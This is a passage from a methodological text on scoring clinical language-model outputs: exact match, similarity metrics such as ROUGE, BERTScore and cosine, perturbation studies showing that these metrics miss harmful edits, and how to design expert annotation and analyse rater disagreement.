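Comparing strict and relaxed scores still helps diagnose errors. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), average F1 on open-ended extraction from scientific papers rose from 20.7 under strict scoring to 42.7 under a medium rule and 71.3 under a lenient one, so many of the strict failures were near misses. Looser rules did not help with questions that asked for an exact count, because a wrong count can't be a difference in wording.

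### Averages and sets of codes

The Lausanne study uses macro-averages, which give each category equal weight. A micro-average pools all items before calculating a score, so common categories dominate. Suppose a model gets 95% of 900 smoking-status fields right and 45% of 100 allergy fields. Its micro-average is 90% and its macro-average is 70%, so the macro-average reflects the poor allergy results more clearly.

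*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) shows a gap of this kind. It compares a model's answers with those of trained staff on 232 questions for clinical registries (databases of patients with a particular condition or treatment). Accuracy was 89.6% across all answers and 84.0% when every question counted equally. The 157 questions with at least 20 answers averaged 91.5%, which implies an average of about 68% for the other 75. The model therefore did worse on the questions that came up less often, though the estimate for each of those questions is rough. Accuracy also varied among the 157, from 12% to 100% on individual questions.

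Some tasks produce a set of codes for each patient. Requiring the whole set to match is usually too harsh, so evaluators measure overlap:

- Jaccard = shared codes ÷ all different codes in either set
- Dice = 2 × shared codes ÷ (codes in the output + codes in the reference)

If the reference has four codes and the output has three, two of which match, there are five different codes in total. Jaccard is 2/5 = 0.40 and Dice is 4/7 = 0.57. Dice is the same as F1, and Jaccard is the Tversky index with both weights at 1. With the Tversky weights that count a missed code four times as much as an extra one, this output scores 0.53. If a paper reports "overlap" without naming the formula, the figure could be any of these.

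All three measures treat a nearly right code as completely wrong. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), a study of linking phrases in notes to standard medical codes, points out that such scores fail when several annotations could be valid.

### How often people overrule a failed match

Saukkoriipi and colleagues counted how many exact-match failures a clinician would accept. Exact match marked 78 of 1,664 answers from Llama 3.1 70B as wrong. An oncologist reviewed all 78 without seeing the reference labels and judged that 15 were correct, 15 contained trivial errors and 48 contained clinically significant errors. Accepting the 15 correct answers raises accuracy from 95.3% to 96.2%.

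The correction is small largely because the team made the task suit exact match. The prompt listed the permitted answers, and the team dropped questions that the annotator had answered differently the second time, about an eighth of those labelled twice. The reviewing oncologist was also the annotator, so a second clinician might have accepted a different number of answers.

Exact match does much worse when answers can be worded freely. In *Med-R³* (2025), exact match agreed with human experts on medical answers about 60% of the time, compared with about 97% for an LLM judge. In *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, Versteeg, De Bruin and colleagues (2026) used a rule-based program to extract the condition each medicine was meant to treat. None of the 50 extractions matched the reference exactly, but 94% contained the right text plus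 some extra. A researcher could use these after trimming the extra text, so both figures are informative.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues used exact match for yes/no, categorical and numeric fields, and an LLM judge for longer phrases such as the final diagnosis. To test the judge, they sorted pairs of phrases into four classes:

- exact: the phrases are identical
- same concept: the meaning is the same but the wording differs, as with an abbreviation
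- similar enough: the phrases are equivalent for the purpose of the study, after some inference
- different: the phrases should not match

A clinician has to decide which answers belong in the "similar enough" class, because that depends on how the data will be used. One output was "no rejection" where the reference was "no rejection, chronic changes". That might be adequate for counting rejected transplants, but it omits the scarring that a kidney specialist wants to know about. Accepting inexact matches also introduced errors. The judge was wrong on 28 of 300 phrases, and in tests it confused rejection grades 1A and 1B.

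Sometimes there is more than one right answer. Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *OpenExtract*, had two researchers and three models extract 15 items from each of ten digital-health papers. The researchers agreed closely but not completely, so the team counted a model's answer as correct if either researcher had given it. They counted an omitted answer as a miss only if both researchers had given it. If one researcher labelled a study's data "tabular" and the other "tabular" and "text", a model could include or leave out "text" without penalty. Under this rule, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.81. The team doesn't report those scores against each researcher alone, so the effect of the rule is unknown.

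The reference can also be wrong. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* found that about 7.5% of the routinely recorded values in its test data differed from the manually reviewed values. In Stinard's benchmark, where software had generated most of the reference answers, a physician audit found 56% of them defective.

### Passes that should have failed

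Exact match can also pass a wrong answer, especially when the scorer only checks for a keyword. In Stinard's benchmark, the response "NOT FOUND IN CURRENT RECORDS" passed against the reference "currently active" because it contained the word "current". For questions about conditional plans, any answer containing "if" passed, regardless of the reference. The scorer was too strict on 40% of the audited answers and too lenient on 5%.

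Keywords can mislead even when they only sort diagnoses into broad categories. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) compares keyword sorting with a physician's scores for 400 patients with chest pain and finds correlations from 0.36 to 0.66.

A model can also score well on exact match by giving the most common answer. In the kidney biopsy study, the number of partly scarred glomeruli (the kidney's filters) was zero in 359 of 400 reports. The five language models got between 299 and 357 of the 400 counts right, so a program that always answered zero would have beaten all of them. Accuracy on such a field means little unless it is compared with the score from always giving the most common answer.

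A correct label can also rest on wrong reasoning. For *TrustMed-RL* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 200 cases in which an automated evaluator had accepted the model's diagnosis. They rated three things that can't be checked by comparing final diagnoses: whether the model had interpreted the findings correctly, whether it had revised its diagnosis sensibly as evidence arrived, and whether it had received the findings it cited.

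Reviewing only the failures therefore biases the corrected score upwards. The Finnish oncologist read every failure, but saw only those of the 1,586 passes where rewording the question had turned a right answer into a wrong one. If 1% of the passes were wrong, those roughly 16 errors would cancel the 15 answers that the review restored. A clinician who has time to read 100 outputs should include a random sample of passes.

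## Scoring by semantic similarity

Exact match fails on free text, so evaluators can use similarity scores instead. These range from counts of shared words to measures that detect medical concepts. All of them give higher scores to text that more closely resembles the correct answer, so a dangerous error that differs from it by one word can still score well, as in the pulmonary embolism example.

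### Shared words: ROUGE and BLEU

ROUGE and BLEU compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-N applies word-overlap recall to n-grams:

ROUGE-N = n-grams shared by output and reference ÷ n-grams in the reference

In a radiology example from a Vitalab tutorial, the reference is "The chest X-ray shows evidence of pneumonia. No pleural effusion is present." The output is "The lungs show infection, and a small pleural effusion is visible." The output contains four of the reference's 12 words (the, pleural, effusion, is), so ROUGE-1 is 0.33. It contains two of the ten two-word sequences, so ROUGE-2 is 0.20. Most of this overlap comes from the statement about pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), where the output contradicts the reference. The word "infection" is roughly right but adds nothing to either score.

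ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. BLEU measures precision rather than recall, combines several values of *n* and applies a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. In this example, BLEU for one- and two-word sequences is 0.25.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats two embeddings as vectors, *u* and *v*, and measures the angle between them:

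cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (‖*u*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

*u* · *v* is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. ‖*u*‖ is the length of the vector *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, if the reference is (1, 2, 2), output A is (2, 1, 2) and output B is (2, −2, 1), all three vectors have length 3.

- Output A: (1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2) ÷ (3 × 3) = 8/9 = 0.89
- Output B: (1×2 − 2×2 + 2×1) ÷ (3 × 3) = 0/9 = 0

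Real embeddings are much longer. The radiology model in *QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) produces 2,560 numbers for each text. Topic, style and clinical facts all affect the same angle, so readers can't tell from the score which of them caused a difference.

### BERTScore

BERTScore keeps a separate embedding for every token and matches each token to the most similar one in the other text. For an output *c* with tokens *x* and a reference *r* with tokens *y*:

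- Precision = (1/|*c*|) × Σ over *x* of the highest cos(*x*, *y*)
- Recall = (1/|*r*|) × Σ over *y* of the highest cos(*x*, *y*)

The reported score is usually the F1 of precision and recall. BERTScore matches greedily, pairing each token with the most similar token in the other text even if that token has already been matched. Because the embeddings also reflect the surrounding words, BERTScore can match "basilar crepitations" with "crackles at the lung bases", an example from *StethoLM* (2026), a study of a model that interprets heart and lung sounds.

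*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* uses semantic similarity to score lists of symptoms. It finds the closest match in the reference list for each item in the model's list, does the same in the other direction, and averages the two results. Invented items lower the first result, and omitted items lower the second.

Semantic similarity scores are quick to compute. On one graphics card, Prabhu and colleagues needed 1.4 seconds to compare 1,000 pairs of reports with BERTScore and 8.8 seconds with their own embedding model. GREEN, which uses a language model to find the errors in a report, took 46 minutes. The same pair of texts also gets the same similarity score every time, as long as the embedding model doesn't change.

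BERTScore's drawback is that it averages over tokens. In a 100-token report, a token that loses its match completely lowers recall by only about 0.01, even if that token is "no". Tests on real reports have found much smaller penalties than the strong one Vitalab's tutorial suggests for the contradiction about the effusion. The tutorial's token similarities seem to be illustrative.

### Measures built on medical concepts

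The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is a large collection of medical vocabularies that gives synonyms, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", a shared code. *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to use it. A concept F-score finds the codes in each text and calculates F1 over them. The SapBERT score works like BERTScore but uses embeddings from a model trained on the UMLS.

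Radiology has its own measures:

- CheXbert checks each report for 14 chest findings and compares the results.
- RadGraph extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them, and calculates F1 over these.
- RaTEScore compares medical terms by their embeddings and tries to account for synonyms and negation.

Concept-based measures ignore filler words, but they can only compare the concepts they extract. CheXbert has no label for the size of a tumour, so a change from 3 cm to 8 cm can leave its score unchanged. A concept F-score that doesn't record negation treats "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" as a match.

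### Why 0.80 has no fixed meaning

A cosine similarity of 0.80 can indicate a close match on one embedding model and unrelated texts on another. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the average similarity of texts from different domains, which should be low. It was 0.76 on BioBERT and 0.91 on PubMedBERT, two models with medical training. Unrelated explanations scored only about 0.30 to 0.40 in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), which used a model trained to place paraphrases close together and other texts far apart. Without such training, a model may place all its embeddings in a narrow cone, so that the angle between any two texts is small.

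Length and format also affect similarity scores. Reports that follow one template share most of their words, which raises all the scores towards the top of the scale. Prabhu and colleagues describe a correct match that scored 0.89 and a near miss that scored 0.88. A correct essay-length answer may score far lower when the reference is a terse note, which is partly why the Lausanne team stopped using similarity scores for its neurology cases.

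Evaluation software often compares a cosine with a fixed cut-off. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined tools that do this. One, from the LlamaIndex library, counts an answer as correct by default if the cosine is at least 0.80. On Frias's test pairs, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

An evaluator can make a raw score easier to interpret by reporting two baselines from the same embedding model. The first is the average score when each output is compared with another patient's reference. The second is the average score between two clinicians' texts about the same patient. If these baselines are 0.75 and 0.83, a score of 0.80 is moderately good, but if they are 0.35 and 0.95, the same score leaves a lot of room for improvement.

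### Setting a threshold

An evaluator needs a cut-off score to decide whether an output is acceptable. To choose one, the evaluator asks clinicians to label a sample of outputs as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the scores, then counts both kinds of error at each possible cut-off. Suppose the clinicians label 160 outputs acceptable and 40 unacceptable, and the evaluator rejects every output that scores below the cut-off. The weighted error total in the table is the number of unacceptable outputs missed, multiplied by a weight, plus the number of acceptable outputs rejected.

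| Cut-off | Unacceptable outputs rejected (of 40) | Acceptable outputs rejected (of 160) | Youden's J | Cost if both errors count equally | Cost if a missed error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 16 | 8 | 0.35 | 32 | 248 |
| 0.80 | 28 | 32 | 0.50 | 44 | 152 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 80 | 0.40 | 84 | 120 |

Youden's J, the share of unacceptable outputs rejected minus the share of acceptable outputs rejected, is highest at a cut-off of 0.80. Because this sample has four acceptable outputs for every unacceptable one, maximising J amounts to treating a missed error as four times as serious as a false alarm. If the two are equally serious, the best cut-off is 0.70, because acceptable outputs are common and a higher cut-off would reject too many of them. If a missed error is ten times as serious, the best cut-off is 0.90.

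The score can also be compared with having no score. With equal weights, accepting everything gives a weighted error total of 40, only 8 more than the cut-off of 0.70. If a missed error counts ten times as much as a wrongly rejected output, rejecting everything and having a clinician read it all gives a total of 160, compared with 120 at a cut-off of 0.90. That cut-off still sends 116 of the 200 outputs to a clinician and lets four bad ones through. McKinney and colleagues describe a formal version of this method, decision curve analysis, which compares a model's net benefit with that of treating all patients or none.

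The evaluator should then freeze the cut-off and test it on new outputs. Frias tried a rule that combined cosine with word overlap. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of good and bad texts classified correctly) was 0.75 on one set of test pairs but 0.53, barely better than guessing, on a set from a separate writing session. A small sample also leaves the results uncertain. If a cut-off catches 36 of 40 unacceptable outputs, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%.

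### Small edits that reverse the meaning

If bad outputs score as high as good ones, no cut-off can separate them. The table shows edits that would change a patient's care but barely change the text. The BERTScores come from *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), and each is an average for whole reports with that kind of error. The last row is a constructed example.

| Reference | Edited text | Clinical change | Similarity |
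|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of tumour" | "Evidence of tumour" | Reports a cancer that is absent | Cosine 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 on three embedding models |
| "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" | "Administer the study drug…" | Gives a drug that should stop | Cosine 0.96 |
| "3-cm mass in the lingula" | "8-cm mass in the lingula" | Overstates the size of a lung mass | BERTScore 0.99 |
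| "left-sided rib fractures" | "right rib fractures" | Names the wrong side | BERTScore 0.99 |
| "Pulmonary edema has improved" | "Pulmonary edema has worsened" | Reverses the trend | BERTScore 0.98 |
| "hydralazine 25 mg three times daily" | "hydroxyzine 25 mg three times daily" | Replaces a blood-pressure drug with a sedating antihistamine | Word-overlap F1 0.83 |

The tumour example is from *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, where the medical embedding model produced the highest of the three scores. Medical training therefore doesn't guarantee sensitivity to negation.

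Frias, who tested the study-drug example, offers an explanation. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's pairs, natural reversals had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while full restatements had only 0.06. A score that depends on word overlap will therefore tend to be higher for the reversal. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. Those models seem to represent negation, but differences in wording usually affect the score more. The test had only ten pairs in each group, and not all the texts were clinical.

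Embedding models also struggle to distinguish numbers, sides and drug names, for a related reason. They learn from the contexts in which words appear, and "3" and "8" appear in nearly the same contexts, as do "left" and "right" and many drug names. Prabhu and colleagues started from a general-purpose model that, before any radiology training, identified the closer match in size 52% of the time and the matching side 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

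Omissions are hard to detect with semantic similarity because an answer can stay on topic while leaving out details. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an answer that left out the specific symptoms scored 0.68 for similarity, which the paper describes as high, but only 0.04 for F1 on medical terms. In a long text, one missing sentence also has little effect on the average similarity.

Conversely, a good output can score low when the reference is written in a different style. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested this on spine MRI reports. Superficial structural changes lowered BERTScore by 11.5%, and paraphrasing lowered it by 6.6%. Clinical errors lowered it no more than paraphrasing did, by 6.6% for reversed negations, 5.3% for swapped locations and 5.5% for exchanged terms. A model that imitates the references' style may therefore outscore a more accurate model that doesn't.

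### ReEvalMed's rewritten reports

Li and colleagues built *ReEvalMed* to test the scores themselves. They had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite 70 chest X-ray reports, changing one of 12 aspects at a time, such as location, severity, size, negation or change since the last scan. Clinicians checked all 400 resulting pairs. Half contain an error that could affect care, and the other half contain a harmless variation, such as "3-cm lesion" for "3-cm mass".

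The study sets three criteria for a good metric. Discrimination means that reports with harmful errors score low. Robustness means that harmless variations score high. Monotonicity means that the score falls steadily as errors become more serious.

The table gives each measure's average score, from 0 to 100, for each of the two kinds of pair. METEOR is a word-overlap score that accepts synonyms, and AlignScore estimates whether one text supports another. The last column comes from *Beyond Scalar Scores*, a follow-up study in which Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of pair.

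| Measure | Harmful errors (should be low) | Harmless variations (should be high) | Correct at the best balanced cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 | 19% |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 | not tested |
| METEOR | 89.4 | 70.2 | not tested |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 | 24% |
| AlignScore | 71.5 | 63.1 | 51% |
| RadGraph | 81.4 | 58.6 | 28.5% |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 | 35.5% |
| CheXbert | 87.7 | 90.4 | 48% |
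| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 | 47.5% |

Seven of the nine measures gave higher scores to harmful errors than to harmless variations. CheXbert and GREEN scored the harmless variations higher, but by margins well within their confidence intervals. Most of the figures in the last column are below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, even though Lu and colleagues chose each cut-off on the same pairs they tested.

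Results this far below chance point to something systematic in the test. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report in the harmful pairs, so that the error was the main difference. They often cut the surrounding text in the harmless pairs, so that a measure could not score well just because the rest of the report matched. The harmful pairs therefore shared more text. If BERTScore's rule were reversed, so that a high score meant danger, it would get 76% right, but nobody would expect the reversed rule to work on real outputs. The results are good evidence that these measures track the amount of changed text, but weaker evidence of how often a measure would prefer a harmful report when both reports have the same amount of context.

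Li and colleagues tested monotonicity by rewriting four reports at five levels of severity, from changes of style to contradictions. Scores on all the measures fell when the number of serious errors rose from one to several. But they rose from minor factual errors to a single serious one, and again from several serious errors to a logical contradiction. In both cases the more serious error changed less of the text. Four reports is a very small sample, but *AgentsEval* (2026) found similarly unsteady trends for BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore on two larger sets of texts in which people had counted the clinical errors.

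### Perturbation tests in 2026

Other tests avoid the problem of unequal context by planting errors in a copy of a reference report and scoring it against the original. Without the errors, the copy would get a perfect score. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) did this with chest CT reports. Several errors in one report lowered BERTScore by only 0.02, but lowered RadGraph by 0.40 and GREEN by 0.61. A single error lowered RadGraph by 0.09 and GREEN by 0.08.

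RadGraph reacted to rewording as well as to errors. When Sharma and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase reports without changing their meaning, RadGraph scores changed by between −42% and +69%, depending on which model had written the report. A language model also planted the errors, and nobody independently checked its edits, so some of the rephrasing may have changed the meaning. *CT-FineBench* (2026), by contrast, reports that RadGraph, BERTScore and RaTEScore barely react to errors of location or size.

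Clinical notes show the same pattern. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, planted 11 kinds of defect, one at a time, in 40 reference consultation notes. ROUGE, BERTScore and a simplified concept F-score changed by at most 0.037. The team works for a company that sells note-writing software and was promoting its own alternative, but the altered notes are public, so anyone can repeat the test. Clinicians also found unsupported statements in 32 of the 40 original reference notes, so an accurate output would sometimes lose points for leaving them out.

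Prabhu and colleagues tried to fix the embedding model itself. They trained it on millions of examples that differed in details such as size, side and severity, and it then ranked 99.6% of synthetic test examples correctly. Real reports were much harder. For these, the team changed the side of one finding and checked whether the altered report scored lower than a harmless paraphrase of the whole report.

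| Method | X-ray reports | CT reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of whole reports | 10% | 7% |
| Embeddings compared sentence by sentence | 45% | 63% |
| GREEN | 81% | 78% |

When cosine similarity was computed over whole reports, the paraphrase nearly always scored lower than the report with the wrong side. Comparing sentence by sentence helped a lot, because one wrong word makes up a larger part of a sentence than of a report, but it still failed in more than a third of the CT reports and over half of the X-ray reports. For evaluators using embeddings on long texts, comparing sentences is probably still better, since it takes little extra computing.

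Similarity scores are better at detecting very bad outputs. Adding three false findings to a report lowered the cosine similarity by 0.216 on average with the trained model and by 0.140 with the original one. Outputs that are blank, cut short or about another patient should be even easier to detect. Reviewers can therefore find gross failures with little effort by sorting outputs by similarity and reading the lowest few per cent, without needing an exact cut-off.

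Before relying on a similarity score for finer distinctions, an evaluator can run a small perturbation test on local documents. For each of 50 reference texts, a clinician writes one harmful edit and one harmless edit that changes about as many words. The evaluator counts how often the harmful version scores lower. If that happens in about half the pairs, the score doesn't distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones in those documents.

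## Collecting expert annotations

Clinicians can spot when an output confuses left and right or omits a "no", but their ratings depend on what the evaluator asks them. The evaluator has to decide which quality raters will judge, write criteria, choose a scale and a unit to rate, select raters, run a pilot, hide the source of each output, have several people rate some of the same outputs, and resolve disagreements. Mistakes at most of these steps leave recognisable patterns in the ratings.

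### Naming the quality and writing criteria

Experts need specific criteria, because "quality" is too broad to rate. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing criteria into seven groups: hallucination, omission, the amount of revision a text needs, faithfulness to the source, bias or harm, the quality of the evidence, and fluency. The evaluator should pick only those that bear on the decision, because each one takes time to rate and raters may not distinguish between similar ones. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight criteria. Their ratings of the severity and likelihood of potential harm had a correlation of 0.91, so using both criteria added little.

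Each criterion needs a definition and examples, especially of borderline outputs. For the criterion "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", psychiatrist C gave a high mark only if the response said explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave 2 out of 5 in 163 of the 170 cases where A gave 4. Such a regular pattern suggests that raters are reading the criterion in two ways rather than rating carelessly. Two yes/no items, one for each reading, would have separated what the response contained from what each psychiatrist wanted.

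One clinician's criteria may also reflect that clinician's priorities. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote separate rubrics for the same cases, and each rubric was used to rank the same ten outputs. The median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between clinicians' rubrics ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across experiments. Ignoring ties, two rubrics with correlations in this range would put about 69% to 79% of output pairs in the same order. It is therefore worth having at least two clinicians draft the criteria.

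### Choosing the scale and the unit

A yes/no scale is quick to use, but it can count a trivial slip as heavily as a dangerous error. Longer scales allow finer distinctions but produce more disagreement among raters. Raters can also count errors, or edit the text until it is acceptable, and the evaluator can then measure how much they changed.

Every rating scale needs a label at both ends. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every criterion, but later interpret high harm scores as more harm. A rater who reads a scale backwards will tend to give low scores where the others give high ones.

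Experts can annotate whole answers, sentences or single facts. Whole-answer ratings can hide errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected ratings of whole chatbot answers and of their separate sections. Most answers with three or more sections and a perfect average accuracy rating had at least one section that was marked as wrong in the final labels.

### Selecting, training and blinding the raters

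Raters should know the specialty and, where possible, do the work that the output is meant to support. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a benchmark on treatment decisions in lung cancer, checked whether its reference labels were clinically plausible by having two oncologists who routinely treat the disease label a sample of the cases without seeing those labels. Even medical experts said they needed to do more research for 12% of their judgements in the study by Cecil and Freedman. Without that option on the form, those judgements would have looked confident.

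In a pilot, all raters score the same few outputs, compare their reasons and help revise the instructions. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, recommend retraining raters and repeating the ratings until Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) reaches about 0.7. This is sensible for a pilot, but if raters repeat the main evaluation until they agree, the final kappa mostly measures how well they have negotiated. The evaluator should report agreement on new outputs that the raters scored independently.

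Blinding means hiding which model or person wrote each output. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 41 reported blinding, 20 reported that raters knew the source, and 80 did not report whether raters were blinded. Removing the name may not be enough if one model has a recognisable style. Asking raters to guess the source at the end is a simple way to check whether the blinding worked.

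### Overlap and adjudication

At least part of the sample should have several raters. The Lausanne translation ratings had no overlap, so nobody could tell whether a low rating came from a strict clinician or a difficult letter. Too little overlap is also a problem. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, seven residents rated 31 summaries, with two residents per summary. Seven residents make 21 possible pairs, so each pair would have shared one or two summaries on average. Kappa for the pairs ranged from −0.23 to 1, which probably reflects the tiny samples as much as how well the residents agreed. Philipp and colleagues used a better design, in which many physicians rated a core set of questions and others gave extra ratings where they were needed.

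An adjudicator then decides the disputed cases. The evaluator should keep every original label and its written reason next to the final verdict. Adjudicators should also record their own view before they read anyone else's comments. Cecil and Freedman did this with their medical experts, some of whom saw no error at first and reported one after reading the comments. Comments can help adjudicators find errors they missed, but can also persuade them to report errors that don't exist. Storing the verdicts from before and after reading the comments lets the evaluator check how often adjudicators changed their minds.

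### Whole answers or sentences: CQA-Eval

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how the unit of rating affects agreement between raters. They took 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app, each with an answer from physicians, and generated one more answer to each question with GPT-4 and another with Llama 3.1 405B, for a total of 300 question-answer pairs. They hired six physicians through a freelance site and split them into two groups of three, so three physicians rated each pair.

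Each physician rated 150 answers in two ways. In the coarse design, they rated the whole answer. In the fine-grained design, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted within the full answer. They judged correctness, relevance to the question, and whether the answer disclosed risks and contraindications. The physicians alternated between blocks of the two designs, which limited the effects of practice and fatigue.

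Agreement in the table is measured by Randolph's kappa, where 1 is perfect. For the last column, the team combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer. An answer was rated incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, but it needed only one relevant sentence to pass on relevance and one sentence mentioning a risk to pass on risk.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence | Sentences combined |
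|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Risk disclosure | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

A physician can check a factual claim, such as "isotretinoin is not an antibiotic", without reading the rest of the answer. Relevance depends on what the patient asked and what the other sentences cover, and one physician called the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" for this reason. Risk disclosure was hard to rate in both designs because raters had to notice what was missing. When physicians rated six answers again at the end of the study, their whole-answer ratings of risk disclosure matched their earlier ones only 47% of the time. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks.

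The high agreement on correctness is weak evidence that the physicians would find the same errors. Average correctness scores in the fine-grained design were between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, so nearly every rating was favourable. Two physicians who each flagged 3% of items at random would agree on 94% of them, which gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the number of categories.

The unit also changed which answers looked best. Physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens, GPT-4's 124 and Llama's 170.

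| Source of the answer | Correctness, whole answer | Correctness, by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length and elaboration for correctness, and that rating one sentence at a time prevented this. This is plausible, but they did not vary length separately from style or content. Raters who score single sentences also can't penalise omissions, so the whole-answer scores may partly reflect useful content that the short answers left out. Rating completeness as a separate criterion would help distinguish the two explanations. An evaluator can also check whether longer answers from the same source get higher correctness scores.

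Fine-grained rating took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for coarse rating. Rating only three sentences cut the time to about the coarse level, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from six sentences. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the three sentences are among the six. Sampling is reasonable for estimating a model's average correctness but poor for clearing an individual answer for use. If an answer has eight sentences and one is wrong, a random three will miss it 62.5% of the time.

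### What explains disagreement in HealthBench

Bologna and colleagues changed the task to improve agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (February 2026), looked for the sources of disagreement in existing ratings. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, a response and one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

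Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variance in the met/not-met labels:

| Source | Share of label variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, so the 15.8% doesn't mean that unclear criteria caused that much disagreement.

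The remaining variance includes both disagreement and real differences between good and bad responses, because the model has no term for the individual case. Two physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance of 0.11 within cases, out of a total of 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement accounts for about 61% of the label variance, including the 2.4% from strictness. Differences between cases that the criterion doesn't explain account for roughly another 23%.

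Most attempts to explain the remainder failed. The benchmark's topic labels did not reduce it, and no two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians did no better within their apparent specialty, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had rated. Text embeddings predicted disagreement no better than chance. Disagreement was highest for responses of middling quality, but this follows partly from how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality, which was by the share of physicians who passed the response.

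Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, which allowed a comparison across 8,526 cases.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical evidence itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. But the tags for these kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The criteria may also contribute to the higher odds, since disagreement was highest, at 30%, in the group of cases about whether a model seeks missing context. No physician rated the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from physicians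 who would rate the same case differently on another day.

### Train raters, add raters or rewrite the criteria?

Training HealthBench's physicians to be equally strict would do little to reduce their disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. This may not hold for other scales, because a yes/no label on a specific criterion leaves less room for differences in strictness than a five-point rating. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the most lenient and the strictest psychiatrist differed by 0.55 points on average, even after 90 minutes of joint training.

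Rewriting vague criteria also seemed unlikely to help much in HealthBench, where evaluative wording and length together explained about 1% of disagreement. Adding missing details to the cases, such as the patient's age and current medicines, looks more useful. But real patients leave such details out, and a test that always supplies them can't measure how a model responds without them. If a test leaves them out for this reason, the criterion should specify what a good response does when information is missing.

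Adding raters makes an average score more stable, but it doesn't settle a dispute between two clinical positions, because the average depends on how many raters hold each position. The pattern of disagreement, including on a few outputs that raters score twice, can help evaluators decide whether to add raters.

| Pattern in the ratings | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One rater scores higher than the others on nearly everything | Different strictness | Train with shared examples |
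| Raters split on one criterion across many outputs | Two readings of the criterion | Rewrite it or divide it |
| Raters split on one case across many criteria | Missing information | Complete the case, or say how to treat the gap |
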